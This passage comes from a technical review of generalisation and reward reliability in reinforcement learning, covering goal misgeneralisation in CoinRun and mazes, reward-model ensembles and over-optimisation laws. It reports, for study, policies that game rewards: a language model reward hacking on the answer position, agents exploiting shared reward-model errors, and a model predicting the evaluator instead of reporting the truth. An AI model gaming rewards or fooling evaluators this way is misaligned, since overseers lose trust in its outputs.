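| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Here too, the training score is a poor guide to performance on new levels. As the number of training levels increases from 100 to 8,000, the small network's training score falls at every step while its score on new levels rises. The deeper network's training score stays between 97.7% and 99.4%, while its score on new levels rises from 67% to 98%.

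Each agent trained for 256 million steps. An attempt takes about 100 steps on average, according to OpenAI's post about the same work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. An agent trained on 100 levels therefore played each one about 25,000 times, and an agent trained on 16,000 levels played each about 160 times. Even 160 attempts per level were enough to leave a small gap between performance on training levels and on held-out ones.

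The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the game as well as the network. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap didn't fall below 1 percentage point until they had 64,000 mazes. In a harder platform game with several coins per level, agents with 100 training levels scored 14.0 on those and 2.2 on new ones. With 409,600 levels, they scored about 15.2 on both. Adding levels to the platform game eventually raised the training score too. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to easier levels teaching skills that the harder ones require.

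### Repeated actions in Atari

An easier test for memorised sequences is to disturb the agent's actions. The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and the emulator that researchers adopted as a benchmark starts each game in the same state. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions without looking at the screen. The paper recommends *sticky actions*, where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one.

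Like the wet floor in the maze, sticky actions disrupt a memorised list of actions but not a policy that responds to the screen. With a repeat probability of 0.25, a list of 20 actions in which each differs from the one before runs exactly as written about 0.3% of the time. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that sticky actions drastically changed the performance of an algorithm that exploited the fixed sequence of events, but did not hurt algorithms that learn more robust policies, such as DQN.

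Passing this test rules out only one kind of memorising. A policy can recover from slips and still fail when somebody moves a wall, as in the maze. Cobbe and colleagues cite maze experiments by Zhang and co-workers in which sticky actions often failed to stop agents from memorising their levels.

Random actions can still help as part of training. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and found that replacing some of the agents' actions with random ones improved scores on new levels more than any of the standard remedies they tried from supervised learning, such as altering the images or penalising large weights. They expect the benefit to vary between games, which fits the theory of Ghosh and colleagues.

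Machado and colleagues recommend that researchers hold out some games when choosing an algorithm's settings, and report results on those games. The benchmark has about 60 games, and some teams adjusted the settings using all of them, or separately for each game. Settings chosen either way can fit those particular games even if no single policy has memorised anything.

### Changed physics

A policy trained in simulation can fail on a physical robot, because the robot will never match the simulator exactly. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of mismatch. Some change at every step, such as sensor errors or gusts of wind, while others last for a whole attempt, such as a heavier body, a worn motor or a new camera. A policy might cope well with random changes at each step and still fail when the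 robot's body is always 20% heavier than it was in training.

They compared TRPO, PPO and DDPG, along with several modifications meant to make policies more robust. Training and test conditions differed in noise, in physical settings or in both. They found that the usual practice of picking an algorithm by its training return leads to the wrong choice if the policy must cope with new conditions. The CoinRun table makes this finding plausible. A walking policy can gain speed by timing each step to the robot's exact mass, which raises its training score but makes it perform worse when the mass changes.

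The algorithms are old, and their rankings probably don't carry over to current ones, but the lesson about how to choose still applies. Zhao and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict everything a robot will meet outside the simulator. If a policy succeeds with a heavier body, that is evidence that it can handle heavier bodies, but at best it gives some reason to hope that the policy can handle slippery floors.

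### The coin at the end of the level

In the CoinRun experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, the coin was still at the far right of every new level, so an agent could pass whether its goal was to collect the coin or just to run right.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by moving the coin. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 ordinary levels, far more than the deeper network in the earlier experiment needed to do well on new levels. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and monsters competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only if it happened to run or jump into it.

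This failure is now usually called *goal misgeneralisation*. In new conditions, the policy competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Koch and colleagues say that a policy has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does, whether or not the network represents the goal anywhere.

In new conditions, an agent may competently pursue the wrong goal, or it may die or get stuck, which is called a *capability failure*. Both lead to a low return, so a tester who records only the return can't tell them apart. They also have different remedies. Training on more levels of the same kind discourages memorising, but can still produce an agent that is very good at reaching the wrong place.

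To test how persistent the shortcut was, Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of training levels, then tested them all with random coins. As the share rose, fewer runs ended with the agent at the end of the level without the coin. The paper plots these rates but doesn't give the figures. A reader of the team's LessWrong post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated from the graph that 2% was enough to cut the failures to about a third. The same reader noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. Some of the agents may have learned that running right wasn't enough without getting good at anything else, though nobody in the discussion tested this.

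A 2% share of unusual levels can change what an agent learns, but it would hardly affect an ordinary test score. Suppose an agent always runs right, which completes every normal level and collects half of the randomly placed coins by accident. On a test set with 2% random coins, it would score 99%. Testers have to report results on the unusual levels separately or use a test set that contains only those levels.

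#### Coins collected by accident

An agent can collect many coins by accident, so a high collection rate doesn't by itself show that it has learned to pursue them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only ran right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%.

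With 50,000 levels, chance in which levels were chosen would change a score like this by less than half a point, so the trained agent's lead of 3.63 points is probably real. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent gained this lead by avoiding monsters and other hazards. They saw it run past the coin and then jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

The agent's gain over the baseline, as a share of the largest possible gain, is a fairer summary of such a test. If every coin is reachable, that share is (59.13 − 55.50) / (100 − 55.50), or about 8%.

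| Agent | Coins collected | Distance covered from baseline to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs right, jumps at random | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 8% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE, after a person picked the goal | 71.70% | 36% |

ACE is a proprietary method from the company where Armstrong and some of his colleagues worked. It explores levels where the coin has been moved, without receiving reward, and proposes two goals that fit the rewards seen in training. The agent then either pursues both goals or trains further on the one a person selects from two pictures. This is a sensible way to resolve an ambiguous goal, but ACE learned from the changed conditions before its test, so its score doesn't measure how a policy copes with a change it has not encountered before. ACE also missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's claim to have solved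 the CoinRun problem is premature.

#### Looking inside the agent

Earlier work looked for a CoinRun agent's goal by examining its network. The agent had been trained on ordinary levels, and part of the network seemed to assign value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, that value had generally disappeared. The network's estimate of future reward rose much more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

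So the earlier analysis would have suggested the wrong goal, because it used levels where the coin and the end of the level always appeared together. However, Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from a later version that looks slightly different. Some of the change inside the network may therefore be a response to the different graphics.

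### Other shortcuts, and goals with no right answer

Koch and colleagues found the same pattern in games adapted from Procgen. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

In another game, the agent earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were scarce and collecting all of them was a good plan. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. The rules and the shape of the maze were the same as in training, but the new ratio of keys to chests made collecting every key a waste of time.

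In a third experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem, and the testers then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. Training gave it no reason to prefer yellow things to gems or the reverse, so the result measures the agent's own bias towards colour. A developer can't use this result to call the policy robust or fragile without first deciding whether the task was to reach gems or yellow things.

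### How much variety breaks the shortcut

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun failure and widened the range of coin positions in training. Agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Encouragingly, the training levels didn't have to cover every position in the test. It was apparently enough that running to the end no longer guaranteed the coin.

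Adding variety to training doesn't always work so easily. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reused the maze with cheese in the corner and mixed in some levels with the cheese elsewhere. In one set of experiments, the unusual levels kept the cheese within a square around the corner, and the researchers varied the size of that square. At every size they tried, agents trained on levels drawn at random from the mixture did badly when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

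The alternative is to choose training levels by *regret*, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the policy gets. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point, and 1 level in 1,000 has it away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per level on average, so random sampling provides almost no training signal to change its behavior. But its regret is 0 on the ordinary levels and up to 1 on the unusual ones. A method that searches for high regret will find the unusual levels and train the agent on them far more often than once in 1,000.

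The regret-based methods raised the share of unusual levels in training, and in some cases this reduced the failure. But the best possible return is unknown in most real tasks, so these methods depend on a good estimate of regret. They also can't select a level that the generator never produces. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, a policy that goes to the cheese and one that goes to the corner both have zero regret on every level.

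### Language models that learn the position of the answer

The coin experiment has a close counterpart in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate on every question, yet the policy learned to choose answers by position, and this change in behaviour also appeared on data outside the training set.

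If each training question has four options and the correct answer is always A, a policy that always picks A scores 100% in training and about 25% after the options are shuffled. A better test for this shortcut never puts the correct answer in A, so that the policy scores 0% instead of getting some questions right by chance.

A model can pick up the pattern from its prompt, without any training on it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in a prompt's few worked examples so that the answer was always A. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models wrote explanations for choosing A that didn't mention the pattern. Shuffling the options is therefore a better way to check for this problem than reading the model's reasoning.

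### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Most comparisons on language models are between training methods, rather than tests of one suspected shortcut. The main alternative to reinforcement learning is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on example answers and is the first step of RLHF.

In an influential early study, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarisation and instruction following. For instance, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. RLHF generalised better, especially when the new inputs were very different from those in training, but it made the models' answers much less diverse. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also describes RLHF models as concentrating their probability on the most likely answers, and adds that they may lose the base model's ability to give well-calibrated probabilities.

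The loss of diversity is itself a weakness when conditions change because, as Lochab and colleagues noted, the one remaining answer may stop working. The two findings are compatible, since a model can answer an unfamiliar prompt well and still give nearly the same answer every time.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) argued more strongly for reinforcement learning. Its tasks include navigating city streets and a card game in which the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained by reinforcement learning generalised to new rules and to changes in the images, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning appeared to memorise the training rules.

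The training data alone can't explain this difference. As long as face cards always count as 10, a model that uses the rule in the prompt and one that has memorised "face cards are 10" give the same answers, so a reward for correct answers favours neither. A more likely explanation is that the starting model already used the rule in the prompt, at least some of the time. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model close to where it started, so it may have preserved that ability. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards somebody else's answers and can overwrite the ability.

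If so, part of the advantage comes from avoiding damage to the starting model's abilities. Giving the starting model the same held-out test would check this. A trained model that scores higher than the starting model has learned something that transfers, while one that scores the same has only avoided forgetting. The experiment also doesn't compare the two methods in isolation, because reinforcement learning began from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The paper found that this first stage was still necessary to stabilise the model's output format.

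Later work has narrowed the claim. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better but looks for the cause in the data, and proposes filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. The data explanation is plausible, since GRPO in effect filters its own data by learning nothing from prompts that are too easy or too hard. The paper also notes that supervised fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model can match or beat reinforcement learning in some settings, particularly for small models.

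The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning has often performed better than supervised training on changed tasks when the supervised examples were narrow. It is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that supervised training memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. The model that learned to pick option A shows that reinforcement learning can also memorise a shortcut.

### Predicting what later training will achieve

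Developers often train in two stages, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and must choose which model to take from the first stage into the second. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics. Higher accuracy after the first stage did not reliably lead to higher accuracy after the second, so accuracy alone was not a reliable way to choose. Some models with better first-stage scores ended up worse than models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

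Two other measures predicted the final result much better. One is the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is correct. The other is the model's error in predicting the text of held-out worked solutions. This error can rise while accuracy is still improving, a sign that the model is fitting its examples too closely.

Sampling many answers per question can distinguish models with the same average accuracy. In an invented example, two models each average 30% on 100 questions. Model A always solves the same 30 and never the other 70, while model B has a 30% chance on every question. With 64 attempts per question, A still solves only 30, but B solves nearly all 100 at least once. GRPO gets no learning signal from A because its answers to any given question are all right or all wrong. B's groups nearly always contain both right and wrong answers, so training can make it solve the questions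 more reliably.

Real models fall between these extremes. When a question has few possible answers, a model can also get it right by guessing within 64 attempts. The results come from mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, so they may not hold for RLHF.

### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test

Koch and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected that its position mattered. If they had changed only the background colours, the agent might have passed while still relying on the coin's usual position. A held-out test detects only the shortcuts that fail under the conditions it changes. Its results also lose their value if developers keep using the same test to choose between policies, or if its questions have leaked into the training data.

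Testing a policy under many different changes makes the results depend less on one person's suspicion about what might go wrong. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with more than 100 different sequences of training stages and tested each on more than 250 changed environments, aiming to predict an agent's behaviour from its training history. This matters for language models, which are also trained in several stages, because the last stage alone may not determine which goal the finished policy follows. However, the environments all came from one family of games, so they still share whatever features their designers kept fixed.

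In RLHF, the hardest shortcut to test for is predicting the evaluator's judgment instead of reporting the truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained to predict whether code is correct, which may learn either policy. Both give the same answers whenever the evaluator is right, so even accurate evaluations throughout training may not distinguish them. They differ on code written to fool the evaluator. Testing for this requires examples that the evaluator gets wrong and another way of knowing the correct answer.

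## Retrained reward models: how far a policy depends on one estimate of human preference

In RLHF, a single reward model usually scores the policy during training, and that model also comes from a training run with a seed. A different seed would have produced somewhat different scores, and perhaps a different policy. To find out how much this matters, researchers train several reward models on the same comparisons and look for answers that they score differently. They then train a policy against one reward model and score its answers with the others. Better answers should score higher under all the reward models, but if the policy has learned the quirks of the one it was trained against, part of the improvement should disappear under the others.

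### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, each with a different random seed. They then trained each copy as a reward model five times, with five more seeds, for a total of 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article.

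The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples like those in training, so a developer would have had little reason to choose between them on accuracy. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on the Reddit comparisons (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on the assistant comparisons (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The differences appeared when the researchers used the models to select answers. In *best-of-n* sampling, a policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model's favourite becomes the output. The table gives the share of Reddit posts for which two reward models selected the same summary out of 16:

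| Size of reward models | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds selected the same summary less than half the time, though two models choosing at random would agree only about 6% of the time. Larger models agreed no more often than small ones. Results for the assistant task were similar.

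Several of the 16 summaries may be about equally good, so comparing scores is more informative than comparing choices. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, it scored its selections 2.21 points higher than an average summary. Models with other pretraining seeds scored the same selections only 1.68 points above average. About three quarters of the improvement therefore remained under their scoring, and the rest was specific to the model that made the selections. Models with the same pretraining seed gave a gain of 1.96 points, so they shared some of its errors.

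Best-of-n can only select from answers the starting policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from where it started. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at intervals during RLHF and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was small and the two models came from different pretraining seeds. The policy was moving towards answers that the reward model it was trained on scored highly but the others did not.

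### Ten scores for one answer

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models under identical conditions and applied them to RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with an accepted and a rejected answer. Scores ran from 1 to 20. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the variance of the ten scores for the accepted answer, and the variance of the ten differences between the accepted and rejected answers. The averages were:

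| Prompts | Variance of the score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a lot on this scale. Much of that variation is harmless, because only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter. One reward model may score every answer to a prompt 2 points higher than another and still rank the answers in the same order.

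Such constant offsets can't explain all of the disagreement. Subtracting one score from the other cancels them, so the last column would contain only zeros if they were the only cause. If the scores for the two answers varied independently and by similar amounts, the variance of the difference would be about 8.4 for chat and 9.4 for reasoning. By that measure, offsets account for nearly all of the variation on reasoning prompts but only about 70% on chat.

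The remaining variation does not always change which answer scores higher. If the accepted answer leads by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, nearly every model will still score it higher. But the size of the lead affects training, because it determines how strongly the policy moves towards the better answer.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) shows how relying on one reward estimate can cause harm, using a choice between three answers. The worst answer also has the most uncertain reward estimate, so it sometimes looks best by chance. In 1,000 simulations, a policy that ignored this uncertainty did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that gave less weight to uncertain estimates. The example favors the cautious policy, since avoiding the most uncertain answer also means avoiding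 the worst one.

They also trained 80 language-model policies with the usual method and 80 with a variance-aware one, and the returns of the variance-aware policies varied less. But the variance-aware method multiplies the KL penalty by the variance of the reward estimate. Where that variance is above 1, the larger penalty also keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which would reduce the spread in returns even if the method did not identify the unreliable scores.

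### The over-optimisation curve

Disagreement between reward models shows that some of them must be wrong, but it doesn't show when further training starts to make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured that by replacing human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained a policy against one of these smaller models, using PPO without a KL penalty, and scored its answers with both that model and the gold model.

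The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where α sets how quickly the policy improves at first and β how quickly the improvement erodes. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at d = 4.5, a divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.8 points. At d = 12.2 the whole gain has gone, although the small model's score may still be climbing. The formula doesn't hold very near the start, where its slope would be infinite.

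Best-of-n sampling follows a slightly different curve, d · (α − β · d). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fit when they tested it with 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula chosen after seeing all the results.

Random errors in the reward slow the improvement but don't easily explain the decline. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, a policy trained for high scores is rewarded partly for better answers and partly for lucky noise. But if the rewards and noise are normally distributed, the true reward still rises whenever the score does. For the true reward to fall, the errors have to grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model can keep favoring length even when extra text only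 makes an answer worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors that grow in this way, though they did not measure the two kinds separately.

The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a KL penalty had slowed it down, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

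Direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted them well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. These policies still learn from a limited set of comparisons and can extrapolate wrongly from them.

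### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the gain from 1.8 to 3.1. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. It gained less because it started out better.

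More comparisons helped too, although fewer than about 2,000 barely improved the reward model at all. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve, they prove that

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If σ and p are both 1, the limit set by the data is 3.8 points for 600 comparisons and 5.2 points for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%.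 Allowing more divergence than the logarithm of pM doesn't raise the limit further and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), even when simulated annotator noise flipped a third of the labels. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the experiment is stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

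These newer experiments applied best-of-n and reweighting to answers that a fixed model had written. No policy went through reinforcement learning, and no people labelled the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected among at most 8,192 answers, which corresponds to a divergence of about 8, and reinforcement learning can move a policy further than that.

### Combining several scores

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Suppose three reward models give answer P scores of 8, 5 and 2, and answer Q scores of 5, 4 and 3. The variance is 9 for P and 1 for Q.

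| Rule | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 4 | P |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | Q |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | 3 | Q |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 4.1 | 3.9 | P |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.5 | 3.5 | Q |

The last four rules are all forms of the pessimism described in the theory section. They give up some expected reward to protect against an answer that only one model scores highly. Taking a minimum also requires the reward models to share a common zero, because otherwise the model with the lowest offset would always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty during training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

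In best-of-64 sampling on the Reddit task, summaries selected with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models with the same pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. Taking the minimum score of the five with different seeds, a more cautious method, gave 88.3%, which was lower than averaging them.

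The benefits and limits are clearer in reinforcement learning. The next table gives the larger model's average score for Reddit policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models:

| KL coefficient | One reward model | Mean of five, same pretraining seed | Mean of five, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
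| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

As the penalty weakens and the policy moves further, the score in every column rises and then falls. Different pretraining seeds delay and reduce the decline but don't prevent it. A bigger reward model helped far more. With a single 3-billion-parameter model, the score was still rising at the weakest penalty, where it reached 1.73. An ensemble of five such models with different pretraining seeds reached 2.37. But pretraining a language model five times is expensive, and few developers would do it just for a more reliable reward.

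The larger scoring model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the answers. The table may therefore understate the decline.

Subtracting a multiple of the variance has done less well in other tests. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) subtracted 0.1 times the variance from the mean score of an ensemble of 20 reward models, a multiple that had worked best in the earlier work that proposed the penalty. They measured the probability that a 7-billion-parameter policy was worse after training than before, according to a separate reward model fitted to human preferences. As they allowed the policy to move further from its starting point, this probability rose from 28% to 64% with the mean score alone and from 27% to 62% with the variance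 penalty.

In the example with P and Q, a multiple of 0.1 doesn't change the winner either. A larger multiple can do harm because it favours answers the reward models agree on, whether or not they are good. In a simulation with 50 possible answers, a multiple of 1 raised the probability of ending up worse from 16% to 29%.

Their own method instead subtracts a weighted average from each score, giving more weight to the more certain scores, and then divides the result by that score's variance. For P and Q the weighted average is 4.1, so P gets (5 − 4.1) / 9 = 0.1 and Q gets (4 − 4.1) / 1 = −0.1. An ordinary baseline would give 0.5 and −0.5. The policy still moves towards P, but the update is a fifth as strong. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the method kept the probability of ending up worse between 5% and 7%. The benefit was smaller for a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and there was none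 at one of the tighter limits on how far that policy could move. A low probability of ending up worse doesn't measure how much the policy improved.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Suppose a third answer, R, is long and useless but gets 7 from all three reward models. Its scores have zero variance, so every rule in the table gives it a combined score of 7, and it beats both P and Q.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several shared errors of this kind, even in ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

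- Assistant policies began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike, but the share rose to roughly half for the policy trained against the ensemble.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward for this task covered only whether a summary was true to the article, and a summary that makes few specific claims has less to get wrong.

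All five reward models learn from posts and summaries of ordinary length, where longer summaries win slightly more often. Their scores differ a little within that range because of their seeds, but all five keep rising with length beyond it. The spread between the scores measures how much the result depends on the seed, so it can be very small even for answers unlike anything in the training comparisons.

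This is also why ensembles handle the noise in Gao and colleagues' account better than the decline. Averaging cancels errors that vary from model to model, but not the error that arises when all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Fresh comparisons

New comparisons on the policy's current answers can correct the errors it exploits, including shared ones. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by

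β · d · log k

In the invented example, with d = 4.5, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 3.0. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it. It is probably optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same, so each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve. A policy that has already improved should have less to gain, just as their larger policy had less to gain.

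Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, provide some experimental support for using the policy's own answers. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, with another reward model in place of human annotators. The one trained only on answers from an existing dataset correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it would train. The one trained only on the policy's answers correctly ranked 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy's. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the policy's answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

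A test on the policy's own answers is therefore more useful than a high score on a public benchmark, but it goes out of date as the policy changes. Collecting new comparisons also brings back the problem that people's ratings can depend on the learner's past behavior, and it can't correct a mistake that annotators keep making.

### When a more accurate reward model trains a policy more slowly

A reward model's accuracy measures how often it ranks two answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good or a bad answer to a prompt. One reward model scores the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly, but the average policy-gradient update is proportional to the difference between the scores, so it is 50 times smaller with the first model.

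Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores over the policy's own answers the *reward variance*. It is 0.0001 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Multiplying all the first model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Rescaling would not work if the reward model already gave very high or low scores to answers that the policy almost never writes, because the scores could then span a wide range overall and still barely differ among the answers that come up in training.

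Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger. The proof assumes very small steps and exact gradients.

To test the effect, researchers compressed the scores of the reward model that stood in for human preferences, without changing their order. The compressed model was perfectly accurate by their definition and had a reward variance of 0.11. The five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59–66% of the policy's answers correctly. Within six passes through the prompts, the compressed model improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes, one of the ordinary models also worked better than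 the original model with uncompressed scores.

The advantage may not last, because in longer runs with the less accurate models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Reward variance affects how fast the policy changes, and accuracy affects whether those changes are improvements. Which reward model works best also depends on the algorithm. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group of answers, which should undo a uniform compression of the scores but would also enlarge any noise in them.

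The same reward model can also have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several starting policies, the reward model that produced the best results depended on the policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward. A developer who switches to a new starting policy therefore has to test the reward model again.

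## Corrupted feedback: what models learn from random and wrong rewards

A new seed changes a reward model only slightly. A harsher test replaces the correct reward with a random or deliberately wrong one and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. A random reward serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. If a model's score rises just as much with random rewards, the content of the reward did not cause the gain, which must come from something else in the training or from the test.

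### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the rule that decided which answers earned a reward of 1. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, it had solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
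|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
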